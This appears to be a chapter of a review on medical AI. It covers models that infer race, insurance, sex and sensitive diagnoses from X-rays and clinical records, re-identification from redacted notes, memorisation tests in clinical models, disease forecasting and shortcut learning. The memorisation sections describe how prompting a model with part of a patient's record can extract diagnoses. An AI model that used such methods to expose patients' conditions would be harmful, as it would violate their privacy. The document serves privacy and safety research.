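The researchers trained three kinds of network to distinguish public from private insurance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, and the worst reached about 0.62 and 0.61. When they assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.51, so the training procedure alone did not produce the result.

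Black patients in these data were less likely than White patients to have private insurance, but two tests count against the explanation that the networks inferred race and guessed insurance from that. First, the best model that used only age, sex and race scored 0.59. Second, when the researchers trained and tested the networks on White patients alone, the best one in Boston still scored 0.70. At Stanford, where only about 2,500 X-rays of White patients were available for training, the best score fell to 0.65 and the other two to about 0.58.

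The study's use of three broad age bands, the youngest covering ages 1 to 39, weakens the demographic comparison. A network can estimate age more precisely from an X-ray, so age may help it more than the 0.59 suggests.

The team also repeated the test with nine squares, using a network with an AUROC of 0.67 on whole images. Blanking out one square left the AUROC between 0.65 and 0.67. Keeping only one square gave an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.64, highest for the top left square and lowest for the bottom right. As with race, the signal was spread across the image but somewhat stronger in the upper two thirds.

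### Does poverty show in the body?

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that part of the signal probably lies in the patients' bodies. Years of stress, poor nutrition and worse medical care might leave faint traces in bones, blood vessels or soft tissue. They argue that differences between hospitals cannot fully explain the result, because it was strongest in the Boston data, which come from a single hospital.

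This argument is weak because the Stanford collection was much smaller, which the researchers give as the likely reason for its lower scores. A single hospital also has several machines, wards and routes to treatment. The hip X-ray models described earlier could identify the make of scanner almost perfectly, so differences within one hospital can leave traces in an image.

The study also pooled two kinds of frontal X-ray. In one, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from behind. In the other, the beam enters from the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand and is X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. If publicly insured patients more often had the second kind, a network could score above chance just by recognising the view.

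Illness is also hard to rule out. The researchers counted Medicare as public insurance, and Americans under 65 mostly qualify for Medicare through long-term disability or kidney failure, so some of the public group were seriously ill by definition. An X-ray can be free of every abnormality on the study's list and still show thin bones or wasted muscle. Those would be real physical differences, but they would reflect disability rather than the effects of poverty.

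The researchers accept that positioning and exposure remain plausible explanations. A stronger test would compare patients X-rayed on the same machine, in the same ward and in the same position. If the AUROC stayed near 0.70, the case for a bodily difference would be much better.

### Anatomy, settings, illness and social conditions

Gichoya and colleagues ran part of that test for race. Their networks could still identify race when limited to images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. The researchers also point out that the Boston and Stanford patients all had their X-rays in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

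That presumption is open to doubt. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take an X-ray affects how a model classifies the patient's race. Reducing the influence of these settings also made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in under-served groups. Testing on one type of equipment would not rule out this effect, because two technicians can use the same machine differently.

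Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the shapes in each X-ray and counted how many pixels had each shade of grey. Models could identify race to some extent from these counts. This fits the finding that networks do not need any particular region of the image. The shades depend on both the exposure and the density of the patient's tissues, so either could explain the result.

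*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes the differences between two sets of medical images in words. It compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, found large differences in how often they looked normal, and concluded that mostly non-biological factors drive the prediction of race. But a difference between two sets of images does not show that a network uses that difference to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues also obtained high scores when predicting race from X-rays with no recorded abnormalities.

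The best evidence that a network can infer race indirectly comes from ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Sex was easy to infer, with the Stanford network reaching an AUROC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 in Los Angeles. Race was much harder, with the same network scoring 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 in Los Angeles. A network trained in Los Angeles on the same view of the heart scored only 0.54 to 0.60.

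Duffy and colleagues then changed which patients they included. When White and non-White patients had the same proportion of men, the AUROC for race was 0.57. It rose as they made the White group more male and the non-White group more female, and it approached 0.84 when all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, because recognising sex was then enough to separate the groups. Doing the same with age raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Changing the racial mix had little effect on how well the networks inferred sex or age.

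Real hospitals never separate patients so completely, but several smaller differences can add up. In the Los Angeles data, 41% of Black patients' records listed chronic kidney disease, compared with 25% of White patients'. A simple model that used only such diagnoses distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did from the videos.

This convincingly explains the weak results from ultrasound. It is harder to apply to chest X-rays, where predictions from age, sex, disease and body build scored 0.65 and predictions from the images scored more than 0.95. The X-ray networks must have used something else, or much more detailed information about the same factors.

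Models infer sex from images of the retina, heart, brain and stomach, often at hospitals that supplied no training data. The most likely explanation is anatomy. Other traits leave weaker traces or none. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2023) found that models could predict age, sex and several scanner settings very well from an American hospital group's routine brain scans, but not ethnic group, marital status or religion.

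Social conditions could affect an image by all of these routes, because poverty influences which illnesses people have, how late they seek care and which clinic they go to. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether hardship gradually marks the body, in which case race should be easier to infer in older patients, who have lived with hardship longer. They found no appreciable difference between age groups. This is evidence against slow accumulation, but not against effects that begin in childhood or come from the clinic.

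A hospital could standardise its exposure settings to remove a signal that comes from them, but removing a signal that lies in bone or tissue may also remove information that doctors need.

### What a score says about one patient

In these results, a model comes fairly close to telling which group a person belongs to for some traits but not for others. People may misread this as proof that a model can tell who anyone is from their scan. The table below estimates the share of flags that would be correct. It assumes bell-curve scores and a cut-off at which sensitivity equals specificity, and takes the share of people with each trait from the studies.

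| Trait and image | AUROC | People with the trait | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, retinal photograph | 0.97 | 55% | 92% |
| Black, Boston chest X-ray | 0.98 | 20% | 77% |
| Asian, Boston chest X-ray | 0.99 | 4% | 41% |
| Public insurance, Boston chest X-ray | 0.70 | 64% | 77% |
| Current smoker, retinal photograph | 0.71 | 10% | 17% |

The network recognised Asian patients slightly better than Black patients, but more than half of its "Asian" labels would be wrong, because only 4% of the group was Asian.

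The 77% for public insurance is unimpressive given that 64% of the patients had it. At this cut-off, the model would classify about 64% of all patients correctly, which is no better than assuming that everyone has public insurance. Half of the people it marked as privately insured would not be. The best possible cut-off would raise overall accuracy to about 68%.

The model can be more reliable for groups than for individual patients, because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. If someone ran it on 500 X-rays from each of two clinics, one where 80% of patients have public insurance and one where 50% do, the first clinic would have the higher average score more than 999 times in 1,000, on the same assumptions. A company choosing where to open a private clinic, or an insurer deciding which districts to avoid, could use that average without reliable information about any single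 patient. The average could also badly mislead them, because a different scanner at one of the clinics might shift every score there.

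## Experiments that infer sensitive diagnoses and traits from notes and coded records

Doctors and nurses write clinical notes for their colleagues, so the notes include details that X-rays can't show, such as who visited a patient or how well she got on with the staff. Most of these details remain after her name is removed. Coded records contain less of this detail, but a long list of codes can suggest a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

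### Race in notes that do not mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, trained models to tell Black patients from White patients using nurses' notes. They used about 670,000 notes on 28,032 patients from a Boston hospital and 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients from a New York hospital. They first deleted words such as "Black" and "Caucasian", and in New York they also deleted neighbourhoods and area codes that could indicate race. The best model still reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. About 10% of the Boston patients were Black, so under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, only about a quarter of the patients the model labelled Black would actually be Black.

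Some of the words that predicted race were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma". Others, such as "kosher" and "Baptist", were clues to religion that the redaction had missed. Most worryingly, "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" strongly predicted that a patient was White. Nurses should record these signs in everyone, so they may be overlooking them on darker skin. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC in Boston fell only to 0.73.

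Adam and colleagues also showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. They conclude that doctors could not tell if a model was relying on race. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers had chosen four notes that a model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. The conclusion may still be right, since few doctors would think of "pale" as a clue to race.

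To test what harm could follow, the researchers simulated a treatment that White patients received more often than equally ill Black patients. They then trained a model on these decisions and the redacted notes. When the gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the model's recommendations still had a gap of nearly 10 points, even though the words for race had been removed from the notes.

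### From a redacted note to a neighbourhood

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. They redacted the notes with a standard program of the kind American hospitals use to comply with Safe Harbor, a rule that treats a record as de-identified once 18 kinds of identifier are removed. They then trained a small language model to predict six attributes from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model beat guessing on all six, even after training on only 1,000 examples, and it identified sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

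The researchers explain this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A patient's identity, including where she lives and what job she has, affects three things: her protected details, such as her birth date and ZIP code; her medical condition; and other facts about her, such as her hobbies. All three affect what the doctor writes. Redaction cuts the arrow from the protected details to the note but leaves the other two. The patient's circumstances influence both her illnesses and her address, so the illnesses still carry information about the address. In the researchers' example, a redacted note describes a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage, a form of competitive horse riding. A reader can infer that she is a woman and probably lives in a wealthy area.

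The team compared these routes by predicting the borough from three versions of the data. The AUROC was 0.828 with the full notes, 0.784 with the redacted notes and 0.586 with the diagnosis alone. Redaction removed less than a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing.

Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the medical content that makes a note useful also links it to the patient. Their results only partly support this. Predictions from the diagnosis alone were little better than chance, so most of the signal came from the rest of the text. Some of that signal may reflect which hospital the patient used, because NYU Langone has three sites, patients may tend to use the nearest one, and staff at each may write notes differently. Better redaction could remove such clues while keeping the diagnosis.

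### From a neighbourhood to a name

The team also tested whether the six predictions together could single out a patient, since a New York borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more and predicting it alone identifies nobody. They compared the predictions with a list of patients and picked one at random from those who matched. At best, they found the right person 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% when they always guessed the most common value of each attribute. Among the about 17,000 patients tested, that is roughly 58 correct matches instead of one or two.

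The list made the task much easier than it would be in practice because it covered every patient in the test and included the dates of their notes. A voter register contains birth dates and addresses, but it doesn't show who went to which hospital in which month. Public lists are also incomplete, and if a patient is missing from one, any match an attacker finds will be the wrong person. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* discusses a re-examination of Latanya Sweeney's work on Cambridge, Massachusetts. Somewhat fewer than 29,000 of the city's 88,000 residents were identifiable, and only to someone who already knew that they were on both the medical and the public list.

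Jiang and colleagues nevertheless apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and warn that this would expose more than 800,000 people. That doesn't follow, because success rates fall as the pool of candidates grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) analyse this problem in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. If four people share the same attributes, someone who picks among them at random has one chance in four of being right about each, so the group yields one correct match on average, as would a group of 40,000. The expected number of correct matches therefore cannot exceed the number of groups, however large the population.

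The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. Even if the model predicted all six perfectly, this method would correctly match at most 5,760 of the 278 million people on average, or about 0.002%. The figure of 800,000 would make sense only if an attacker had a separate, complete list for every 17,000 or so patients in the country and knew which list each note belonged to.

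Redacted notes can still put patients at risk of re-identification, because an attacker may know more than six broad attributes. The risk falls more slowly with population size when the information is more distinctive. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one face recognition system could pick out 62% of people from the world population using a single photograph, whereas identifying authors by their writing style becomes much less reliable beyond 100 to 1,000 people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four points from a person's location history would be enough to single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. A long clinical note may be similarly distinctive if it mentions a rare disease, an unusual job and a death in the family.

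An attacker may also start with a particular person and look for their record. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* points out that this is easier than identifying the owner of a particular record, because the attacker probably already knows a good deal about the target. An average of 0.34% is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a woman whose former husband is searching for her record.

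### Memorisation and generalisation

The NYU model learned patterns from some patients and applied them to others, which is generalisation. A model can also store details of one training patient and later reproduce them, which is memorisation. They need different remedies, because leaving a patient's record out of the training data prevents only memorisation.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference between inference and memorisation with a 36-year-old patient. If he has a cough and is losing weight, a model should suggest tuberculosis. If he has only high blood pressure and knee pain, but the model suggests tuberculosis because a patient in its training data with the same record had it, the model has memorised that patient.

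The team, led from MIT, devised six tests and applied them to EHRMamba2, a foundation model that, like Epic's Comet, generates likely continuations of a coded record. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records available to researchers, so the team could compare the model's output with the real records.

| Test | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
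| T1 | How closely generated records resemble a training patient's real record | The closest matches were short and mostly contained common laboratory tests |
| T2 | How often the model generates a sensitive diagnosis that was not in its prompt | No patients flagged from basic demographics, more as the prompt grew |
| T3 | Whether a second model can predict sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings | AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 |
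| T4 | Whether the output shows that a patient was in the training data | No significant difference |
| T5 | Whether a sensitive prediction changes when the patient's personal details do | Similar predictions for patients of similar age |
| T6 | Whether patients with rare diagnoses or in small groups face more risk | Concern about two rare diagnoses, no patients over 85 flagged |

T2 comes closest to the harm patients fear. The researchers gave the model the first part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to the sensitive condition, and had it generate many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition. The table below gives the results for prompts of 50 codes. In the table, "infectious disease" means HIV, tuberculosis, hepatitis B or C, or chlamydia.

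| Condition | Patients who have it | AUROC | Patients flagged | Flags that are correct | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.742 | 23 | 41.1% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.751 | 162 | 57.7% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.724 | 202 | 72.1% | 11.4% |

Of the 162 patients flagged for substance abuse, about 93 had the diagnosis and 69 did not. Those 93 were only 8.4% of all patients with the diagnosis, so the model missed about 1,000 of roughly 1,100, which would make it useless for screening. But a flagged patient was almost nine times as likely as the average patient to have a record of substance abuse, which could be enough to change how a doctor or insurer treats them.

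The model flagged 49 patients for substance abuse when the prompt contained only 10 codes, and none when it contained only basic demographic information. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is little risk if an attacker must already know a dozen laboratory results, because someone with that much of the record would have little need for the model to get more.

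This argument is convincing about hackers but less convincing about people who legitimately hold part of a record. An insurer might have 50 billing codes for a customer, none of them for addiction, and want to know whether an addiction code is likely to follow. Generalisation would be enough to predict this.

### Two flagged patients

A flag in T2 doesn't show why the model made the prediction. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable inference, since low counts are common in people with HIV. The fact that someone ordered the count may be a better clue, because HIV mainly destroys a related type of cell, CD4, and doctors often order CD8 counts to monitor patients who have the virus. A specialist could have made the same inference from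 the same record.

Another patient was 48, had a history of falls, and went home soon after arriving at the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. The researchers count this as a failure because the prompt contained no clear sign of drinking. But the model may not have memorised the diagnosis. Heavy drinking is a common cause of falls in middle age, so the model may have applied a real but weak pattern far too confidently. An unsupported guess can be worse for the patient than a memorised fact, because it may be false and still be passed from one doctor to the next.

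T5 is meant to separate these explanations. The researchers changed the patient's age, the only demographic detail the model used, and ran the model again. In one alcohol case, the prediction stayed about the same at similar ages and fell at older ones, which suggests a general pattern. But a model that had memorised a patient might make the same prediction at any age, based on the other codes. The researchers showed that T5 could detect memorisation in a toy model, where changing one digit cut a rare output from 100% to about 2.5%. However, they had built the toy model to respond to that digit.

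T3 is also less reassuring than it seems. The second model could barely predict sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings, but EHRMamba2's own continuations predicted them with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75. EHRMamba2 must therefore have contained the information, and the second model may have been too weak to extract it.

### Language models trained on clinical notes

A better way to detect memorisation is to compare patients whose records were in the training data with similar patients whose records were not. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues did this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model they trained further on 378,035 notes from American family practices. The notes still contained patients' names. For each of six conditions, including depression, HIV and abortion, the researchers chose 400 patients. Half were in the training data,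 and about 50% of each half had the condition. The researchers matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes.

They then had the model write clinical notes from different amounts of information about a patient. When it received only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, its notes disclosed the six conditions with a mean AUROC of 0.53. The score was the same for patients outside the training data, so there was no sign of memorisation.

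When the model also received routine details of the patient's latest appointment, such as those in a reminder, the mean AUROC rose to 0.74, with 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For patients outside the training data, the AUROC for HIV fell by 0.32 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This drop shows that the model had memorised facts about individual patients. Someone in the same household could have known enough to extract them.

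These AUROCs include only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, which was about a third of the notes for HIV and abortion. When the model stated that a training patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had had one. In the whole training set, 7.7% of patients had, and at the same error rates about 80% of such statements would be correct.

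The experiment was close to a worst case because the researchers left names in the notes, chose only training patients who had at least one of the six conditions, and tested the model without the later training that developers use to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. Redacting the notes first would probably weaken the link between a name and a diagnosis, though the NYU results suggest it would not remove every clue.

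Counting copied text can exaggerate the danger. When given the appointment details, the model copied long passages from patients' real notes, but 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms that a patient did not have. However, doctors often paste parts of one note into the next, and a model is more likely to memorise a passage it has processed several times. A hospital could reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training.

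### Forecasting the next diagnosis

Preventing memorisation barely reduces a model's ability to infer. Delphi-2M, the model trained on UK Biobank, can generate artificial medical histories, and Shmatko and colleagues found that these were no more similar to the real histories in its training data than to those of other participants. They then trained a second version entirely on the artificial histories. Its average AUROC was 0.74, about three points below the original's.

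Delphi-2M treats a medical history somewhat as a language model treats a sentence. Each diagnosis takes the place of a word and comes with the patient's age when it first appeared. The researchers also insert "no event" markers, on average one every five years, so that the estimates can change during long periods of good health. From a history the model calculates a daily rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If the rate of a disease is λ and nothing else happens first, the chance of a diagnosis within t days is

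1 − exp(−λt)

A rate of 1 in 10,000 per day means a chance of about 3.6% over a year. To simulate a possible future, the model uses the rates to draw the next diagnosis and the time until it occurs, adds the diagnosis to the history, and repeats.

Delphi-2M's average AUROC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. On Danish records, without retraining, it was 0.67. Accuracy varied a lot by disease. Delphi-2M did about as well as the usual clinical risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but for arthrosis, a wearing of the joints, its predictions were little better than those from age and sex alone. When the researchers simulated participants' future health from age 60, 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct.

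UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and wealthier than the average Briton. *DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model on the records of 1.7 million ordinary patients in and around Boston. The model's median AUROC was 0.871 for predicting a patient's next diagnosis, which typically came 42 days later. The median fell to 0.713 when the model received records up to the end of 2022 and had to predict new diagnoses in 2024.

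| New diagnoses in 2024 | Mean AUROC | Age and sex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 0.731 | 0.642 |
| Mental disorders | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.720 | 0.655 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.657 | 0.641 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Death | 0.693 | 0.716 |

Medical history predicted mental disorders only modestly better than age and sex did, and the model predicted pregnancy and death worse than age and sex alone. If 1% of patients newly receive a certain psychiatric diagnosis in a year, only about 2% of those flagged by a model with an AUROC of 0.73 would go on to receive it, under the same assumptions as before.

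### Future illness and hidden facts

The fall from 0.871 to 0.713 suggests that many "forecasts" describe conditions patients already have. A diagnosis is dated when someone records it, which may be long after the illness began. Shmatko and colleagues note that the next diagnosis is often a consequence of an acute illness or a more precise name for a problem that doctors are already investigating. A model that predicts a diagnosis of depression next month may therefore be detecting depression that the patient already has.

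When a model infers a hidden fact about a patient's present, she often already knows whether it is true. Exposing the fact can harm her, but she can say so if the model is wrong. A forecast is harder to dispute. If a model gives a woman a 20% risk of developing dementia within ten years, she cannot prove the estimate wrong, because it is consistent with her getting the disease and with her staying well. Researchers can only check such estimates years later, across everyone who received them, and by then an insurer may have been charging all of them more.

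A forecast can also change what happens. A patient who drinks less because of the forecast may avoid the predicted illness. If her doctor orders more tests because of it, the doctor may find and record a mild condition that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Some forecasts partly reflect how researchers collected the data. Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia, a life-threatening blood infection, at eight times the rate for people whose data include any other hospital record as for people whose data include none. Hospital patients are sicker on average, but UK Biobank also lacks hospital records for some participants. Two equally healthy people could therefore receive very different estimates if one person's hospital records are missing.

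Patients and doctors could easily miss such flaws because a simulated future looks just like a real medical history. *Medical world models in healthcare* warns that models can generate histories that seem plausible but are not clinically valid. If a doctor shows a patient one simulated future, with diagnoses and ages, the patient may think it will happen to her, when it is only one of many futures the model could generate.

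Shmatko and colleagues suggest that health services, insurers and policymakers could use forecasts added up over whole populations, and that this would need less regulation than using forecasts to treat patients. A health service could plan its dementia clinics this way without knowing who will need them. But Delphi-2M produces a forecast for each person first, so an insurer that ran the model itself would also have the individual forecasts.

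## Experiments on models that rely on misleading associations

A model can predict accurately for reasons that have little to do with illness. For example, Delphi-2M's estimates of septicaemia partly reflect which people's hospital records are missing. A model that relies on such a pattern can fail when it no longer holds. In the best-known medical case, the prediction was accurate because of the treatment patients received, and acting on the prediction would have taken that treatment away.

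### How a shortcut forms

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists these drains among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, because models meant to detect collapsed lungs have detected the drains instead.

Suppose 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung in a hospital's collection already had a drain when they were X-rayed, compared with 5% of the other patients. The drain appears as a bright tube, which is easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so the network learns early in training to detect the tube. Most of its answers are then correct, which leaves few errors from which it could learn to detect the collapsed lung itself.

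The developers then test the network on patients from the same hospital, so drains are just as closely linked to collapsed lungs in the test data. A network that detected only drains would reach an AUROC of 0.875, but it would miss every patient with a collapsed lung who had not yet received a drain. Those patients most need a diagnosis.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, showed that a model can rely heavily on a misleading association without this being clear from its ordinary accuracy. They trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a different strength of link between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam, starting from no link. They then used an image generator to edit each X-ray to look as if it had been taken from the other direction. This edit changed 11% of predictions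 by the model trained without the link and 47% by the model trained with the strongest link. On real images, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models.

To check their generator, the researchers ran a separate classifier on the images whose view they had changed, and it found the original fluid status in only 73% of them. Some of the other 27% may be classifier errors, but some edits probably added or removed fluid. The rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

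Testing a model at other hospitals can expose a shortcut. According to CLP, a trade magazine, researchers at the University of Washington examined several models proposed for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found that they relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. But testing at another hospital only helps if the misleading association is weaker there.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor.

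The project also tested a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia, but the rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a plainer account of the same events, says only that the project's doctors thought it was probably right.

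The rule was dangerous because a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home as low-risk cases, without the intensive care that kept their risk low. More testing would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients would have rarely died at any hospital that treated them aggressively.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

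Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a type of model that is both readable and accurate:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma curve again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw that curve without changing the others.

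The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect the same cause. They are less sure what causes a jump in risk at age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be a chance pattern in the data, and the curve cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A readable model therefore helps most when its error contradicts something doctors already know, and it helps less as it grows because there is more to check. The pneumonia model had 56 curves and pairwise interactions, few enough to check one by one. A second model in the same study, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000.

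### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, researchers at Dartmouth Health, set out to show how easily a neural network finds meaningless patterns. They used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

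The researchers traced the signal to differences in X-ray equipment and to signs of which clinic had taken the image. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already shown that a network could identify the clinic from X-rays in the same collection with over 95% accuracy, and that patients differed considerably between clinics. If people in one city drink more beer, a network can predict beer drinking better than chance just by recognising that city's clinic.

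Attempts to remove these clues had little effect. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* quotes Hill as saying that a model prevented from learning one element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The task is more plausible for beer than for beans, because men drink more beer than women on average and a network can probably infer sex from the bones of the knee. Part of the AUROC of 0.73 could therefore reflect anatomical differences between the sexes, but this would not mean that drinking beer changes the knee. The result is also a reason for caution about the chest X-ray study of insurance type, whose best AUROC was slightly lower.

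### Deliberately biased training sets

Sex and age are much easier to infer from a scan than diet, so they are candidates for shortcuts. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on data in which sex and heart failure coincided. On patients among whom the two were unrelated, its AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on data without the link. For pneumonia, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in the Boston collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the Stanford one.

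Accuracy also fell when the researchers linked the disease to age, obesity, race, marital status or insurance. It did not fall when they linked it to pacemakers, perhaps because few patients had one. With links this strong, a network trained to diagnose a disease often predicted the trait instead.

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, ran a similar experiment on brain scans. In their biased training data, most patients with Alzheimer's disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. When they reversed this pattern in the test data, accuracy dropped sharply, mainly for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that had been rare in training. Reversing the pattern is a harsher test than removing it, because a network that relies on sex then gets most cases wrong instead of performing at chance.

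The drop was smaller when the researchers linked the disease to race. But they could not make this link as strong, because the collection included only 85 Black participants with usable scans. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that race matters less.

### Shortcuts in ordinary data

These experiments show that networks will use a trait if it predicts the label strongly enough in the training data. Hospital data usually contain much weaker links between traits and labels, and a network may encode a trait without using it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) devised a test of whether a network uses a trait it encodes. They gave a diagnostic network a second output that predicted the patient's age or race, and trained 125 versions. The training strengthened the encoding of the trait in some versions' embeddings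 and weakened it in others. If a network uses the trait as a shortcut, versions that encode it more strongly should have larger differences in error rates between groups.

The table gives the correlation between the two. A positive number means that stronger encoding went with greater inequality.

| Diagnosis and trait | Link in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Patients with fluid 3 years older on average | 0.22 |
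| The same, link strengthened | 11 years older | 0.67 |
| The same, link removed | About the same age | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart, race | As found in the Stanford collection | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18, not significant |

The result for enlarged hearts is the best evidence here that a diagnostic model used race in ordinary data. Some versions that encoded race less strongly were fairer and just as accurate, so using race had not made the original network more accurate.

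How well a network encoded a trait was a poor predictor of its fairness. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on data without the link, and by 47% per decade in those trained on data with the strengthened link.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not explain why the acne model worked worse for older patients. Their results support this only weakly, because the correlation for acne is almost as large as the 0.22 they accept as evidence of a shortcut for fluid. The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present, not how many patients it affects.

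Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, are more sceptical that diagnostic networks use race as a shortcut. They cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as well as a network trained only on everyday photographs, and infer that the diagnostic networks relied on race only slightly, if at all. In their own experiment, a diagnostic network's embeddings predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.64. That limits how much a network could use race, but even a weak racial signal could affect patients whose scores are close to the cut-off.

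### Equal ranking, unequal errors

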